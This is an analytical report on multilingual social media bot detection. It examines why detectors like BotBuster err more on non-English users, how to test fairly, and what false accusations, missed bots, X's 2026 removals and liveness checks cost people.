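In Ng and colleagues' test of BotBuster on nine datasets, average accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher for users who wrote mainly in English than for other users. Their results seem to contain a copying error in the row for rtbust-2019, because the two language groups add up to only 68.5% of the users. A fuller table in the appendix has different figures for that dataset, with shares that add up to 100%. With those figures, the non-English average is 97.2% and the gap is 1.5 points.

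The next table uses the appendix figures. The numbers of bots and humans come from *BotBuster* (Ng and Carley, 2023), which describes the original detector.

| Dataset | Labelled bots | Labelled humans | Accuracy, mainly English | Accuracy, others | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| astroturf | 585 | 0 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 0.2 |
| feedback-2019 | 143 | 386 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| botwiki-2019 | 704 | 0 | 97.2% | 95.9% | 1.3 |
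| rtbust-2019 | 391 | 368 | 98.8% | 94.9% | 3.9 |
| stock-2018 | 18,508 | 7,479 | 98.8% | 92.9% | 5.9 |
| gilani-2017 | 1,130 | 1,522 | 97.9% | 97.4% | 0.5 |
| midterm-2018 | 42,446 | 8,092 | 99.6% | 98.6% | 1.0 |
| varol-2017 | 826 | 1,747 | 98.2% | 97.7% | 0.5 |
| verified-2019 | 0 | 2,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.0 |

Two datasets, rtbust-2019 and stock-2018, account for about 70% of the average gap, which falls to 0.6 points without them. BotBuster was never more accurate for the non-English group, so a small gap may well be real, but most of the average gap seems to depend on something particular to those two datasets.

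BotBuster had probably trained on most of the accounts in this test. Ng and Carley built the 2023 version using ten Twitter datasets, including all nine in this test, and kept back only a fifth of the accounts for tuning and testing. Ng and colleagues do not mention excluding accounts that BotBuster had trained on. The new scores are also far higher than the old ones. On varol-2017, the 2023 version had an F1 of 0.46, whereas the new comparison reports an accuracy of about 98% for both language groups. The 2023 version's F1 averaged 0.71 across the nine datasets and fell to 0.61 on TwiBot-20, which it had not trained on.

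F1 and accuracy are different measures, and the developers have since updated the detector. Still, testing on familiar accounts would produce the same kind of jump, and if that happened, the language gap on new accounts could be quite different.

BotBuster's errors on astroturf and botwiki-2019 must all be missed bots, because those datasets contain only bots. Verified-2019 contains only humans, and BotBuster flagged 0.1% of them as bots in each language group. That is weak evidence about ordinary users, because BotBuster's design treats a verified badge as proof that an account is human. In the two datasets with the largest gaps, the additional errors could be missed bots or people flagged as bots.

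### Seven possible causes

The table lists the main explanations for a gap, with a test that would isolate each one.

| Possible cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer training accounts | Cut the English training set to the size of the Spanish one | Label more local accounts, or use fewer features |
| Weaker language tools | Translate the same accounts and run each language's tools on them | Use better tools, or features that ignore wording |
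| Different bot types | Compare error rates for one type of bot at a time | Add examples of the types the detector misses |
| Different posting habits | Compare people who post equally often and share equally many links | Train on people from each community |
| Annotators who do not know the language | Ask native speakers to relabel a sample | Hire native speakers from the start |
| Mixed-language accounts | Report their error rates separately | Identify the language of each post, and use the mix as a feature |
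| Wrong language tags | Check a sample of tags by hand | Ignore posts with too little text to identify |

### Fewer training accounts

A detector that learns from words needs more examples in a language with many word endings. Matyjaszek's Polish word list, which includes inflected forms, has about 5.5 million entries, compared with 473,000 in the English one.

In *Detecting Social Media Manipulation in Low-Resource Languages*, Haider, Luceri and colleagues (2023) measured how the number of training accounts affected detection in Tagalog, one of the main languages of the Philippines. They collected tweets about the 2016 US election and trained a detector to predict which accounts Twitter later suspended. It caught 5% of the suspended accounts when trained on about 1,900 accounts and 22% when trained on about 19,000. These results are only indirect evidence about bots, because Twitter also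 suspends accounts run by people.

Adding far more training data did not keep raising the F1 score. The English detector was trained on nearly 3.9 million accounts, about 200 times as many as the Tagalog one, but both had an F1 of 0.29. However, the English detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the accounts that Twitter had not suspended, compared with about 12% for the Tagalog detector, as calculated from the published precision and recall. More training data may have helped the English detector avoid false alarms, although the accounts also differed in other ways.

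A developer with few labelled accounts can also use a simpler detector. Knauth examined how accuracy changed with the amount of training data and concluded that a few informative features were especially useful when data was scarce.

### Weaker language tools

Some features depend on software or word lists made for English. The 2023 version of BotBuster used a reading-difficulty formula that adds 11.8 school grades for each additional syllable in the average word. If a message averages 0.3 more syllables per word in Spanish than in English, the Spanish version scores about 3.5 grades higher even though it is no harder to read. BotBuster also used ratings of how good, strong and active words seem, taken from surveys of students in Georgia and residents of Durham, North Carolina.

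Ng and Carley (2025), in *Social Cyber Geographical Worldwide Inventory of Bots*, ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of the tools from that of the accounts. They used Google Translate to translate the tweets in three of the datasets above (rtbust-2019, feedback-2019 and stock-2018) into Chinese, Russian and Arabic, and trained detectors on each version. The accounts and labels stayed the same, so differences between the versions must come from the translation or the language model. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three datasets.

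| Language model | English version | Chinese | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 84.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 80.8 |
| Best model made for that language | 89.9 | 90.1 | 72.2 | 88.2 |

With multilingual BERT, scores differed by less than four points between languages. Single-language models did better than it did in English, Chinese and Arabic, but the only Russian model scored about 18 points below the best Chinese one. A weak language model can therefore cause a large gap even when the accounts have not changed. Choosing the best of two or three models by test score also makes the results for languages other than Russian slightly too high.

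The English column is less reliable than it looks. Ng and Carley describe the original datasets as English, but rtbust-2019 came from retweets of Italian tweets, and Ng and colleagues later counted most users in all three datasets as writing mainly in other languages. Comparing the three translated versions with each other is more reliable.

Ng and Carley also asked two general-purpose language models whether each text came from a bot. With the prompt that worked best in English, one model's average F1 was 47 in English, 16 in Chinese, 13 in Arabic and 6 in Russian. Both were small models that current systems have long overtaken, so the gaps may be a different size today.

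A developer could extend the translation test to measure how much of a gap comes from wording. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4% of people who post in English, 5% of the same people when their posts are translated into Spanish, and 8% of people who originally post in Spanish. The change in wording would account for one of the four percentage points in the gap. The other three would come from differences in the people, their labels, or features of natural Spanish that translation does not reproduce. Botcheck's results also suggest that language software plays a limited role, since removing its Spanish tools raised the share of people it flagged only from about 4% to 5%.

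### Different bots and posting habits

Lundberg, Nordqvist and Laitinen, in *Towards a language independent Twitter bot detector*, nearly ruled out both training size and language tools as explanations for differences in accuracy. They classified single tweets, not accounts, and looked for tweets that software had at least partly written. Their detector ignored the text and used ten pieces of information supplied with each tweet, such as the app that posted it and the author's daily number of posts. For each language, they trained it on 4,000 tweets and tested it on another 1,000. Native speakers labelled the Swedish and Finnish tweets.

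The detector still made more errors in Swedish and Finnish than in English. The last two rows below are calculated from its precision and recall, assuming each test set had the same share of automated tweets as the full sample.

| | English | Swedish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tweets in the sample | 22.5% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Tweets sent by dedicated bot software | 21% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
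| All errors | 0.8% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Automated tweets missed | 3% | 23% | 30% |
| Human tweets flagged | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the English automated tweets came from obvious sources, such as weather bots, which could be identified by the software they used to post. Swedish news organisations often used tools for managing several social media accounts, but people also use these tools to post by hand. Many Finnish newspapers shared their articles manually from a phone or web browser, so their tweets looked like those of ordinary users. News organisations were therefore easier or harder to classify depending on how their staff used Twitter.

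The test did not make the training data completely equal. Each language had 4,000 tweets, but about 900 of these were automated in English, 460 in Finnish and 260 in Swedish. This difference may explain some of the gap between English and the other two languages, but not why the detector missed more in Finnish than in Swedish.

Ng and colleagues suggest that local habits could also make people look like bots. They note that people in some regions share devices, and that social media use in parts of Southeast Asia and Africa is often collective or commercial. A detector trained mainly on Western users may classify those patterns as unusual. This is plausible, but they did not test whether these habits raise the false positive rate. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's German results give a more concrete example, since most of the politicians Botometer wrongly flagged had been inactive.

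A researcher could separate the effect of posting habits from that of language by comparing English and Spanish speakers who post equally often and share similar numbers of links. If the accuracy gap disappears, habits probably caused it. For bots, the researcher could compare one type at a time, such as news feeds in both languages. If the detector misses a local botnet, training it on a few labelled examples from that botnet may be enough to fix this, as in the LOBO tests.

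### Annotators who do not know the language

People labelling accounts in an unfamiliar language may miss jokes, quotations and references. Matyjaszek found Polish Reddit users who jokingly wrote "beep boop" or copied the replies of well-known bots. Some real bots posted lines from films and television series, which looked like chaotic but human replies to anyone who did not recognise them. Annotators may therefore need to know the films and series as well as the language.

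Wrong labels can make accuracy appear to differ between languages even if the detector works equally well in both. For example, suppose a detector catches 86% of 500 Spanish-language bots and wrongly flags 4% of 500 Spanish-speaking humans. If annotators mislabel 50 of the bots as human, the detector will correctly flag about 43 of them, but the test will count those as false positives, along with the 20 humans it wrongly flagged. The apparent false positive rate will be 63 ÷ 550, or 11.5%, nearly three times the true rate.

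Native annotators can also follow different rules. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) describes a large collection of accounts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Under its guidelines, annotators could label an account as a bot if more than 40% of its posts were advertising. A shopkeeper who writes every advertisement by hand could be labelled a bot under that rule but a human in an English dataset. Each annotator labelled 1,020 accounts, including 20 easy ones used to check their work, and had to label at least 80% of the easy ones correctly. An annotator with a true accuracy of 70% on such accounts would pass about a quarter of the time.

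In the clearest test, native and non-native speakers would independently label the same accounts, using the same definition of a bot. If the detector's apparent false positive rate is lower when measured against the native speakers' labels, poor labelling explains part of the gap. Researchers have not run this test on the English and Spanish datasets discussed here.

### Mixed-language accounts and wrong tags

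BotBuster's "non-English" group probably includes many people who speak English. Under the 80% rule for the English group, someone who posts 75% in English and 25% in Spanish counts as non-English, as does someone who never writes in English.

The language tags came from X, which tags some posts "undefined". Posts that contain only a link, a picture or emojis have little or no text from which to identify a language. Someone who writes entirely in English could end up in the non-English group if a quarter of their posts contain only links. This might help explain why that group contains 43% of the users in midterm-2018, a collection built from US election hashtags. If so, part of the reported gap is between people who write posts and people who mainly share links.

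The Tagalog study could have a similar problem. Haider and colleagues collected the tweets using English election keywords and had an average of only 1.2 Tagalog tweets per account, so a single wrong language tag could put an English-speaking user in the Tagalog group.

Matyjaszek treated mixed language as evidence. In the Polish Reddit data, 42% of words were English. The detector used dictionaries to count the Polish and English words in each comment. About 14,700 words appeared in both dictionaries, so the detector assigned those to whichever language was more common in the rest of the comment. It also allowed for Polish words typed without accents.

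Matyjaszek trained the models on comments from before 2025 and tested them on comments from January to November 2025. The best model was 98.1% accurate and caught 96.7% of bot comments. Its precision was 99.5%, meaning that 99.5% of the comments it flagged came from bots. About half of the test comments came from bots, so the model must have wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the human comments.

The result shows that a detector can work well without separating languages first, but not how much the language features helped, because Matyjaszek did not retrain the models without them. Most of the bots also identified themselves openly, and some may have had comments in both the training and test data. Polish words counted as evidence that a comment was human, partly because many of the bots posted in English. A person writing in English in a Polish community could therefore be more likely to be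 mistaken for a bot, but the study does not report error rates by language.

### How well the remedies work

The table summarises the main results for each remedy. These results come from different data and tasks, so scores in different rows should not be ranked against one another.

| Remedy | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Language-agnostic features | A detector trained on Swedish and Finnish tweets was 98.2% accurate in English | Single tweets, not accounts |
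| Translation into English | BERT was 84.7% accurate on translated Spanish tweets, compared with 85.2% for a Spanish model on the originals | The difference is too small to choose between them |
| One multilingual language model | Average F1 of 81 to 84 in four languages | The non-English accounts were translations |
| Transfer from English | Tagalog F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.21 with little training data, and from 0.34 to 0.35 with more | False positives rose too |
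| Local training data | English-trained detector made errors on 0.8% of English tweets; Swedish-trained detector, 3.9% | Single tweets, not accounts |
| Language mix as a feature | 98.1% accuracy on later Polish Reddit comments | The effect of the language features is unknown |

Language-agnostic features transferred surprisingly well in Lundberg and colleagues' tests. Their detector, trained on Swedish and Finnish, wrongly flagged only 2 of 3,869 human tweets in English, although it missed 90 of 1,131 automated ones. A simple decision tree did better on English than a random forest, which suggests that the forest had overfitted to Swedish and Finnish users. The researchers conclude that training on two languages works better than training on one, but their figures do not consistently support this. The random forest misclassified 2.8% of English tweets after training on both languages, but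 only 1.7% after training on Finnish alone.

Translation lets developers use strong English tools, but tests of it can easily mislead. *FedACK* (2023) presents a detector with a component that maps text in different languages to similar rows of numbers. Its developers found no public dataset for testing bot detection across languages, so they translated half the accounts in an existing dataset into Chinese. The component improved accuracy, but the test could not show how the detector would handle people who actually post in Chinese, who may behave differently.

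A single multilingual model is convenient, but good models made for one language scored six to seven points higher in Ng and Carley's translated data. *Spam and Sentiment Detection in Arabic Tweets Using MARBERT Model* (2026) also cites earlier research in which Arabic models outperformed multilingual ones, although the tasks were sentiment and sarcasm detection. A multilingual model makes more sense for languages such as Russian, where the specialised model did poorly in Ng and Carley's test.

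Ng and Carley then applied the multilingual detector to about 31 million users who had posted about the coronavirus. It classified 14.7% of users posting in English as bots, 18.7% in Portuguese, 28.3% in Japanese and 59.5% in Thai. They had tested it only on English, Chinese, Russian and Arabic text, so the differences between the other languages may come from its errors. The Thai result is especially doubtful because the detector found no bots that claimed to be in Thailand.

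The Tagalog study of transfer from English had a serious drawback, because it did not test whether a detector trained only on English accounts would work in Tagalog. Haider and colleagues first learned a row of numbers for each English and Tagalog word from how people used it. They used a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs to align the two sets, so that words with similar meanings had similar numbers in both languages. They then trained a detector on labelled Tagalog accounts, starting from these aligned numbers and using no English labels.

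With about 1,900 training accounts, transfer raised recall from 5% to 15%, but precision fell from 85% to 39%. In a test set of about 4,800 accounts, the number wrongly flagged therefore rose from about 14 to 340. Transfer also raised F1, but because 31% of the accounts had been suspended, flagging every account would give an F1 of 0.47, better than any method in the study.

Research on related tasks suggests that developers should choose training languages carefully rather than default to English. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025) found that English was the least useful training language for recognising which program wrote a text in another language, and Russian was the most useful. In *CEAID* (2025), which tested detectors of machine-written text in Central European languages, every model trained on only one language ranked in the bottom ten, but the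 best and worst combinations of training languages differed by only about 3%.

*When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) compared ways of training a hate-speech detector for 14 languages. Training on all the languages together raised the Spanish score from 92 to 95 but lowered the scores for seven other languages, including Persian, which fell from 82 to 70. Training on groups of languages where a detector trained on one had worked well on the others gave 96 in Spanish and 85 in Persian, and did not lower the score in any language. Detecting hate speech depends more on the meaning of the text than detecting bots does, so the same groups might not work for bots.

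Direct tests on accounts in other languages are still rare. The Arabic accounts in Ng and Carley's study were translations, and their Portuguese figure is an estimate of how common bots are, not a measure of accuracy. Rodič reports a shortage of suitable Arabic datasets. Wang and colleagues plan to build a Chinese dataset of bots that use language models, and to adapt TRACE-Bot to it.

### How to make a fair comparison

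A researcher comparing English and Spanish should choose a sample that suits the question. A random sample of people from each language group shows how often the detector mistakes Spanish speakers for bots on the platform as it is. A matched sample, with similar account ages, posting rates, topics and numbers of links, helps show whether language itself makes a difference. However, matching can hide a real disadvantage. If Spanish speakers share more news and the detector flags them for it, they are wrongly flagged more often, but a sample matched on topic may show no gap.

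The comparison could then follow these steps:

1. Collect both groups from the same platform and period, using equivalent search terms. Keep accounts that post in both languages as a third group, and check a sample of language tags by hand.
2. Have at least two native speakers label each account independently, using one written definition of a bot. Ask bilingual annotators to label some accounts from both groups to check that the standards match. Keep disputed accounts and show how the results change under each possible label.
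3. Remove accounts that the detector trained on, and keep related bots out of both the training and test sets.
4. Use one set of accounts to choose any cut-offs and another to measure the errors.
5. Report the false positive rate and recall for each language, with confidence intervals, and break down the missed bots by type.

The number of people in the test matters a lot. Suppose the detector flags 4% of English-speaking people and 8% of Spanish-speaking people. With 1,000 humans in each group, the standard error of the difference is:

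√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0106

The 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 6.1 points, so the researcher can be fairly confident that a gap exists. With only 100 humans in each group, the interval runs from −2.6 to 10.6 points, so there could be no gap, or one in the opposite direction.

Measuring recall takes more work because bots are rarer than genuine accounts. If 5% of accounts are bots, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 50, so a measured recall of 86% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The researcher can label extra accounts with high bot scores, but must also sample accounts with low scores and weight each group by its share of the population. Otherwise, the test will leave out many of the bots that the detector misses.

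### The cost of equal error rates

If the detector still flags more people in one language, the developer can set a separate cut-off for it. Suppose each language group has 10,000 accounts, including 500 bots, and the detector has these (invented) error rates:

| | Humans flagged | Bots caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, cut-off 0.5 | 380 (4%) | 430 (86%) | 53% |
| Spanish, cut-off 0.5 | 760 (8%) | 430 (86%) | 36% |
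| Spanish, cut-off 0.65 | 380 (4%) | 380 (76%) | 50% |

Raising the Spanish cut-off means that 380 fewer people are wrongly flagged as bots, but 50 more bots are missed. This is worthwhile if wrongly flagging a person is at least as bad as missing a bot. But the developer has to estimate both cut-offs from labelled accounts, and a small Spanish sample may lead to the wrong choice. The developer also needs a rule for people who post in both languages, so that a few more posts in one language don't change their risk of being wrongly flagged by switching them to a different cut-off.

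Ng and colleagues suggest checking for "equalized odds", which means that every group has the same false positive rate and the same recall. In this example, separate cut-offs make the false positive rates equal but leave recall ten points lower in Spanish. Without improving the Spanish detector or flagging more people, the developer could equalise recall only by making the English detector miss 50 more bots, which would not benefit anyone in the Spanish group. Improving the training data or features for Spanish could reduce the difference without making English detection worse.

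Even if a detector had the same error rates in both languages, its precision would be lower in the language where bots make up a smaller share of accounts. Moderators would still need to treat flagged accounts in that language more cautiously.

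## What missed bots and false accusations cost

A missed bot usually does a little harm to many people, who may trust an inflated follower count, lose money to a scam or give up looking for real posts among the spam. The harm from a false accusation falls mostly on one person, who may lose their account and their contact with everyone they knew through it. Platforms publish figures on the accounts they remove, but it is hard to estimate either kind of error from them.

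### Harm without persuasion

Bots can do damage even if nobody believes what they post. Purchased followers, for example, can mislead a sponsor or employer who looks only at the total. Bots can also make a campaign look bigger than it is. Fans of the film *Justice League* used the hashtag #ReleaseTheSnyderCut to demand its original director's version. According to Ng and colleagues, Warner Bros later reported that bots had supplied a significant amount of the support. The studio released that version, but we can't tell from this whether it would have done so without the bots.

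Fraud is another motive for running bots. *Cashtag Piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2019) studied 9 million tweets about US stocks and found groups of accounts that mentioned obscure companies alongside famous ones, apparently to promote the obscure ones. A detector classified 71% of the accounts that posted the suspicious tweets as bots, and Twitter suspended 37% of them within a few months. This is good evidence that someone tried to promote the shares, but it doesn't show how many people bought them.

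Bots can also crowd out other posts. In November 2022, when people in China protested against covid lockdowns, anyone searching Twitter for news from the country's major cities found pornography, gambling posts and advertisements for escorts. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, who blamed the Chinese government for such floods of spam. Bier said in January 2026 that the government had a pool of 5–10 million accounts, registered before X tightened its sign-up rules. The quoted posts include no evidence for either claim. The spam mainly affected people who read Chinese, so the share of bots on the whole platform would not show how bad the problem was for them.

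Some accounts drive people away by harassing them. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, has tracked Spamouflage, a long-running influence campaign linked to China. In ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), he says its accounts are bad at imitating Americans and have "no chance" of tipping a real political debate. He considers them more effective at suppressing information, because they often attack members of the Chinese diaspora. A study that measured only changes in voters' opinions would miss this harm.

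### Did the bots change anyone's mind?

Researchers often find bots in political discussions, but to show that the bots had an influence, they also need evidence that people saw the posts and thought or acted differently as a result. Ng and colleagues write only that bots "are believed" to have affected elections in the United States and Europe, and do not test this.

The number of bots on a platform does not measure their influence. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts with suspected links to China. About 200 of the accounts had posted about American AI data centres, for example blaming the centres for rising electricity bills. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X did not reveal how many people had seen the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

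*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. By contrast, X's announcement about the bot farm had 3.2 million views.

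Linvill told a reporter that no real people had seen the posts. He is probably mostly right about the accounts he found, although people can read a post without liking or replying to it. But 59 accounts are only about 30% of the 200, and a search for one hashtag would miss any accounts that didn't use it. Even so, the bots are a poor explanation for opposition to data centres, which polls showed was already widespread, according to Walker (2026) in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*.

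The strongest evidence against a large effect on voters comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The study surveyed the same Americans more than once and linked their answers to the posts in their Twitter feeds. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and most of the exposure was among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. Users saw far more posts from news media and politicians than from the Russian accounts. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

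The study can't rule out small effects, or indirect ones such as those from news coverage of the campaign. Many of the Russian accounts were also trolls, run by people who typed their own posts. But a post reads the same whether a person or a program published it, so the result is still relevant to bots.

An experiment found that following a bot can move people's political views away from those it reposts. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly, then offered a randomly chosen group money to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted messages from politicians, media organisations and others on the opposite side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly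 more liberal, but that change could have been due to chance.

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the bot is a convincing explanation for the change among Republicans. But they paid people to follow the bot, and it did not pose as a person. Most bots outside the experiment have to reach people who have no reason to follow them.

The two results are compatible. A month of daily posts can change some people's views, but in 2016 very few people saw that many posts from the Russian accounts. An influence campaign's effect therefore depends heavily on how many people see its posts and how often, which a count of its accounts does not show.

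Detector errors can also distort studies of bots' influence. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, which used Botometer to identify bots, compared people who had interacted with bots during climate protests with similar people who had not. The first group later posted more negative messages, but activists remained as engaged in the protests. Botometer probably mislabelled some people as bots, so part of the change in mood could have come from arguments with other humans.

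### What removal counts leave out

X announced three large actions against bots and fake accounts in the second half of 2026:

| Month | Accounts | X's description | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 42,000 removed | Chatbots replying to users without human involvement | How many similar accounts remained |
| August | About 200,000 identified | Suspected Chinese bot farm | What nearly all of them were doing, and how many people they reached |
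| October | 13,000 suspended | Influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia | How many were linked to each country |

The August figure of 200,000 may include accounts that X did not suspend. X's statement said that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy, but did not make clear whether it had suspended all of those counted. The October accounts were not necessarily bots. Sunil (2026) reports in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that X described them as fake accounts that posted and amplified political content. People may have run some of them by hand.

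None of these counts shows what share of the bots X caught. Removing 42,000 chatbots in July was a recall of 84% if there were 50,000 of that kind, but only about 4% if there were a million. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026) quotes one user who welcomed the removals but still saw many automated replies and suspected that there were "millions more left". This is only one person's impression, but X's figure does not contradict it. If Bier's estimate of 5–10 million accounts in the Chinese pool is correct, even the 200,000 accounts found in August would be only 2–4% of that pool.

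The counts don't show how many people X removed by mistake. If 95% of the accounts removed in July were bots, about 2,100 belonged to people. A rising count could mean that X has improved its detector, that there are more bots, or that X has lowered its cut-off and is flagging more people.

Operators can also replace lost accounts. About two weeks after X announced the 13,000 suspensions, Graphika, a company that tracks online networks, reported more Spamouflage activity on X, according to ABC News. One account appeared to replace one that had been removed. Another had over 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked it or its original owner had sold it. Either way, a detector that relied on the account's age or follower count would probably have given it a low bot score.

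There is especially little evidence about enforcement in Spanish. The reports of the three actions do not divide the accounts by language, so they can't show whether X misses more Spanish-language bots than English ones, or whether its detector flags more Spanish-speaking people, as the detectors in the 2019 benchmark did. Researchers could find out only if X published its error rates by language or gave them a sample of its decisions to check.

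### People locked out of their accounts

Ng and colleagues looked for the experiences of people whom platforms had mistaken for bots. In May 2024, they searched the Reddit communities for Instagram, Facebook and Twitter for the phrase "I'm a bot" and read the top 20 threads from each. Of the 60 threads, 41 were about someone whose account had been misclassified, and 30 of those mentioned a consequence:

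| Consequence | Threads |
|---|---|
| Lost access or could not log in | 17 |
| Could not post | 6 |
| Could not interact with posts normally | 3 |
| Could not send messages normally | 2 |
| Other | 2 |

Only nine threads mentioned an appeal. In five, the user could not find a way to appeal, and in the other four, the platform had not replied. One person had been waiting for seven months. Others described missing conversations with friends or being unable to share their art. A paying X subscriber who blocked bots on sight found that X had restricted the reach of their own account.

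Several falsely accused users suspected that they had liked too many posts, followed too many people or scrolled too fast, but the platforms had not confirmed any of these explanations. Some posted less afterwards, so a false accusation can change how someone uses a platform even after they regain access.

These threads cannot be used to estimate how often platforms flag people by mistake. Ng and colleagues searched for a phrase that people use when they complain about being flagged, so the share of relevant threads reflects the search, not the platforms' error rates. They also do not know how many people the platforms flagged in total. People whose appeals succeeded quickly would have less reason to ask strangers for help, so the failure of all nine appeals does not mean that appeals never work. The researchers had only the users' own versions of events, and some of those users may have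 been running automation tools. Ng and colleagues fairly present the threads as illustrations, but their percentages for appeals (55.56% and 44.44%) suggest far more precision than nine posts can support.

The sample came from communities that mostly post in English, so it provides no comparison with Spanish. A similar search in Spanish would find more examples but would have the same problems.

The problem seems to persist. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's software was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users often had to appeal to another AI system. Those errors involved moderation in general, so they do not measure the accuracy of bot detection. But a person wrongly flagged by a bot detector also needs someone who can recognise the error and restore the account.

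### "Bot" as an insult

Users also accuse each other of being bots, often without believing that software runs the account. In *Multilingual Bot Accusations*, Fröhling, Li and Assenmacher collected Twitter replies from January 2011 to January 2023 that contained the word for "bot" in one of nine languages other than English. They counted a reply as an accusation, rather than another use of the word, only if two classifiers both labelled it as one.

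Classifiers identified about 234,000 accusations among 2,395,066 Spanish replies containing "bot", or 9.76%. That is the most of any of the nine languages, well ahead of Portuguese with about 69,000, though Russian had the highest share, at 14.4%. The Spanish total is probably an underestimate, because the classifiers caught only 56% of the accusations in a small sample labelled by people.

The researchers also traced how the meaning of "bot" had changed. They used rows of numbers that represent how people use each word to find the words closest to "bot" in different years. The table gives some of these words in English translation.

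| Language | Close to "bot" in the early years | Close to "bot" in 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | tweet, account, follow | account, block, fraud |
| German | automatic, programmed, account | Ukraine, Putin, propaganda |
| Russian | Russia, stupid, ban | idiot, stupid, Putin |

The word "bot" kept its technical meaning in Japanese. In Russian, it appeared alongside insults and politics from the start. In German, it began as a technical term and was later used in arguments about Russia's war in Ukraine. Annotators in different countries may therefore start with different ideas of what a bot is, which is another reason to give them a written definition.

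Calling someone a bot is a way to dismiss their opinion without answering it. It may also make detectors worse if platforms rely on users' reports. After X's July removals, one user suggested letting the public flag automated replies, The News International reported. This could alert X to fast-spreading spam. But people are more likely to think an account is a bot if they disagree with it, so someone with unpopular opinions could be reported many times without using any automation. Moderators could treat reports as a reason to look at an account, but should not decide whether it is a bot by counting them.

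### Movements dismissed as fake

A detector can wrongly label thousands of people as bots at once. In the vaccine study that Gallwitz and Kreil re-examined, nearly all the "bots" they checked appeared to be people. If those accounts were typical, about 190,000 of the 198,000 accounts the study counted as bots belonged to people. Some of them may have used automation that the check missed, but the study's count would still be far too high.

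False positives can make a movement look fake even if no bots take part. Suppose 10,000 accounts, all run by people, use a protest hashtag. At the average error rates in the 2019 benchmark, a researcher would report 786 bots if the protesters posted in English and 1,445 if they posted in Spanish. A newspaper could then describe the English-language protest as 8% automated and the Spanish-language one as 14%.

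Even a correct finding of bots can mislead people about a movement. Bots on one side of an argument are not evidence that the people on that side are fake or wrong. The two hundred bots that X found posting about data centres repeated concerns that many Americans already had, and X described the debate as legitimate. According to a TechRadar headline, Republicans have asked the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese psychological operation, even though Republicans lead 55% of that opposition.

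Researchers can reduce this risk by checking flagged accounts by hand and by reporting how many people saw or shared the bots' posts. A finding that bots wrote 10% of the posts matters much less if almost nobody read the bots' posts.

### Tests that ask users to prove they are human

In October 2026, X began to give some flagged users a quick way to clear themselves. X said it may test accounts with "unusual or automated-looking activity" (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). Users can record a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026). X also planned to let users wave a hand in front of the camera.

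These are liveness checks, which *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines as a way to tell whether a face, finger or voice comes from a living person at the sensor or from a photograph or other imitation. Passing one shows that a person was there at that moment, but not that they write the account's posts, so someone who runs ten bots might be able to pass the test ten times.

The tests could still be a serious obstacle for a large bot farm. If each took a minute, passing 200,000 of them would take more than 3,300 hours. Most wrongly flagged people would also much rather spend a minute on a test than wait months for a reply to an appeal.

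But some people cannot pass such checks. Cameras may fail to recognise people with facial differences, such as survivors of acid attacks or people healing from surgery. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) cites a survey of adults with facial differences in which 58% of those who had tried passport e-gates said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. In 2025, India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to checks that require people to blink. Neither example involves X's test, which may work better or worse.

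A detector's overall accuracy can hide errors in one language, just as an average error rate can hide errors for one group of people. According to Che, one company's liveness product wrongly rejected only 0.14% of people in laboratory tests, but its certificate gives no separate result for people with facial differences. *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test* (Brown, 2026) makes a similar point about people who cannot give a usable sample or cannot recover on their own after a failed attempt.

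Blind and partially sighted people may have trouble positioning their face in front of a camera, and Kamarushi (2026) argues in *Biometric authentication still needs an accessible fallback* that they need another way to authenticate. Asking people to wave a hand instead avoids some of the problems with face checks but excludes those who can't make the movement.

AiPrise, an identity-checking company, says on its support page *Why is there no selfie video in some verifications?* that a slow connection or cheap phone can also prevent someone from recording a video. Its system then accepts a still image. Users without an Apple device may be unable to use Face ID or Touch ID, which could leave them with only the selfie video until X adds the hand test. Someone who criticises a government under a false name may be able to record a video but afraid to.

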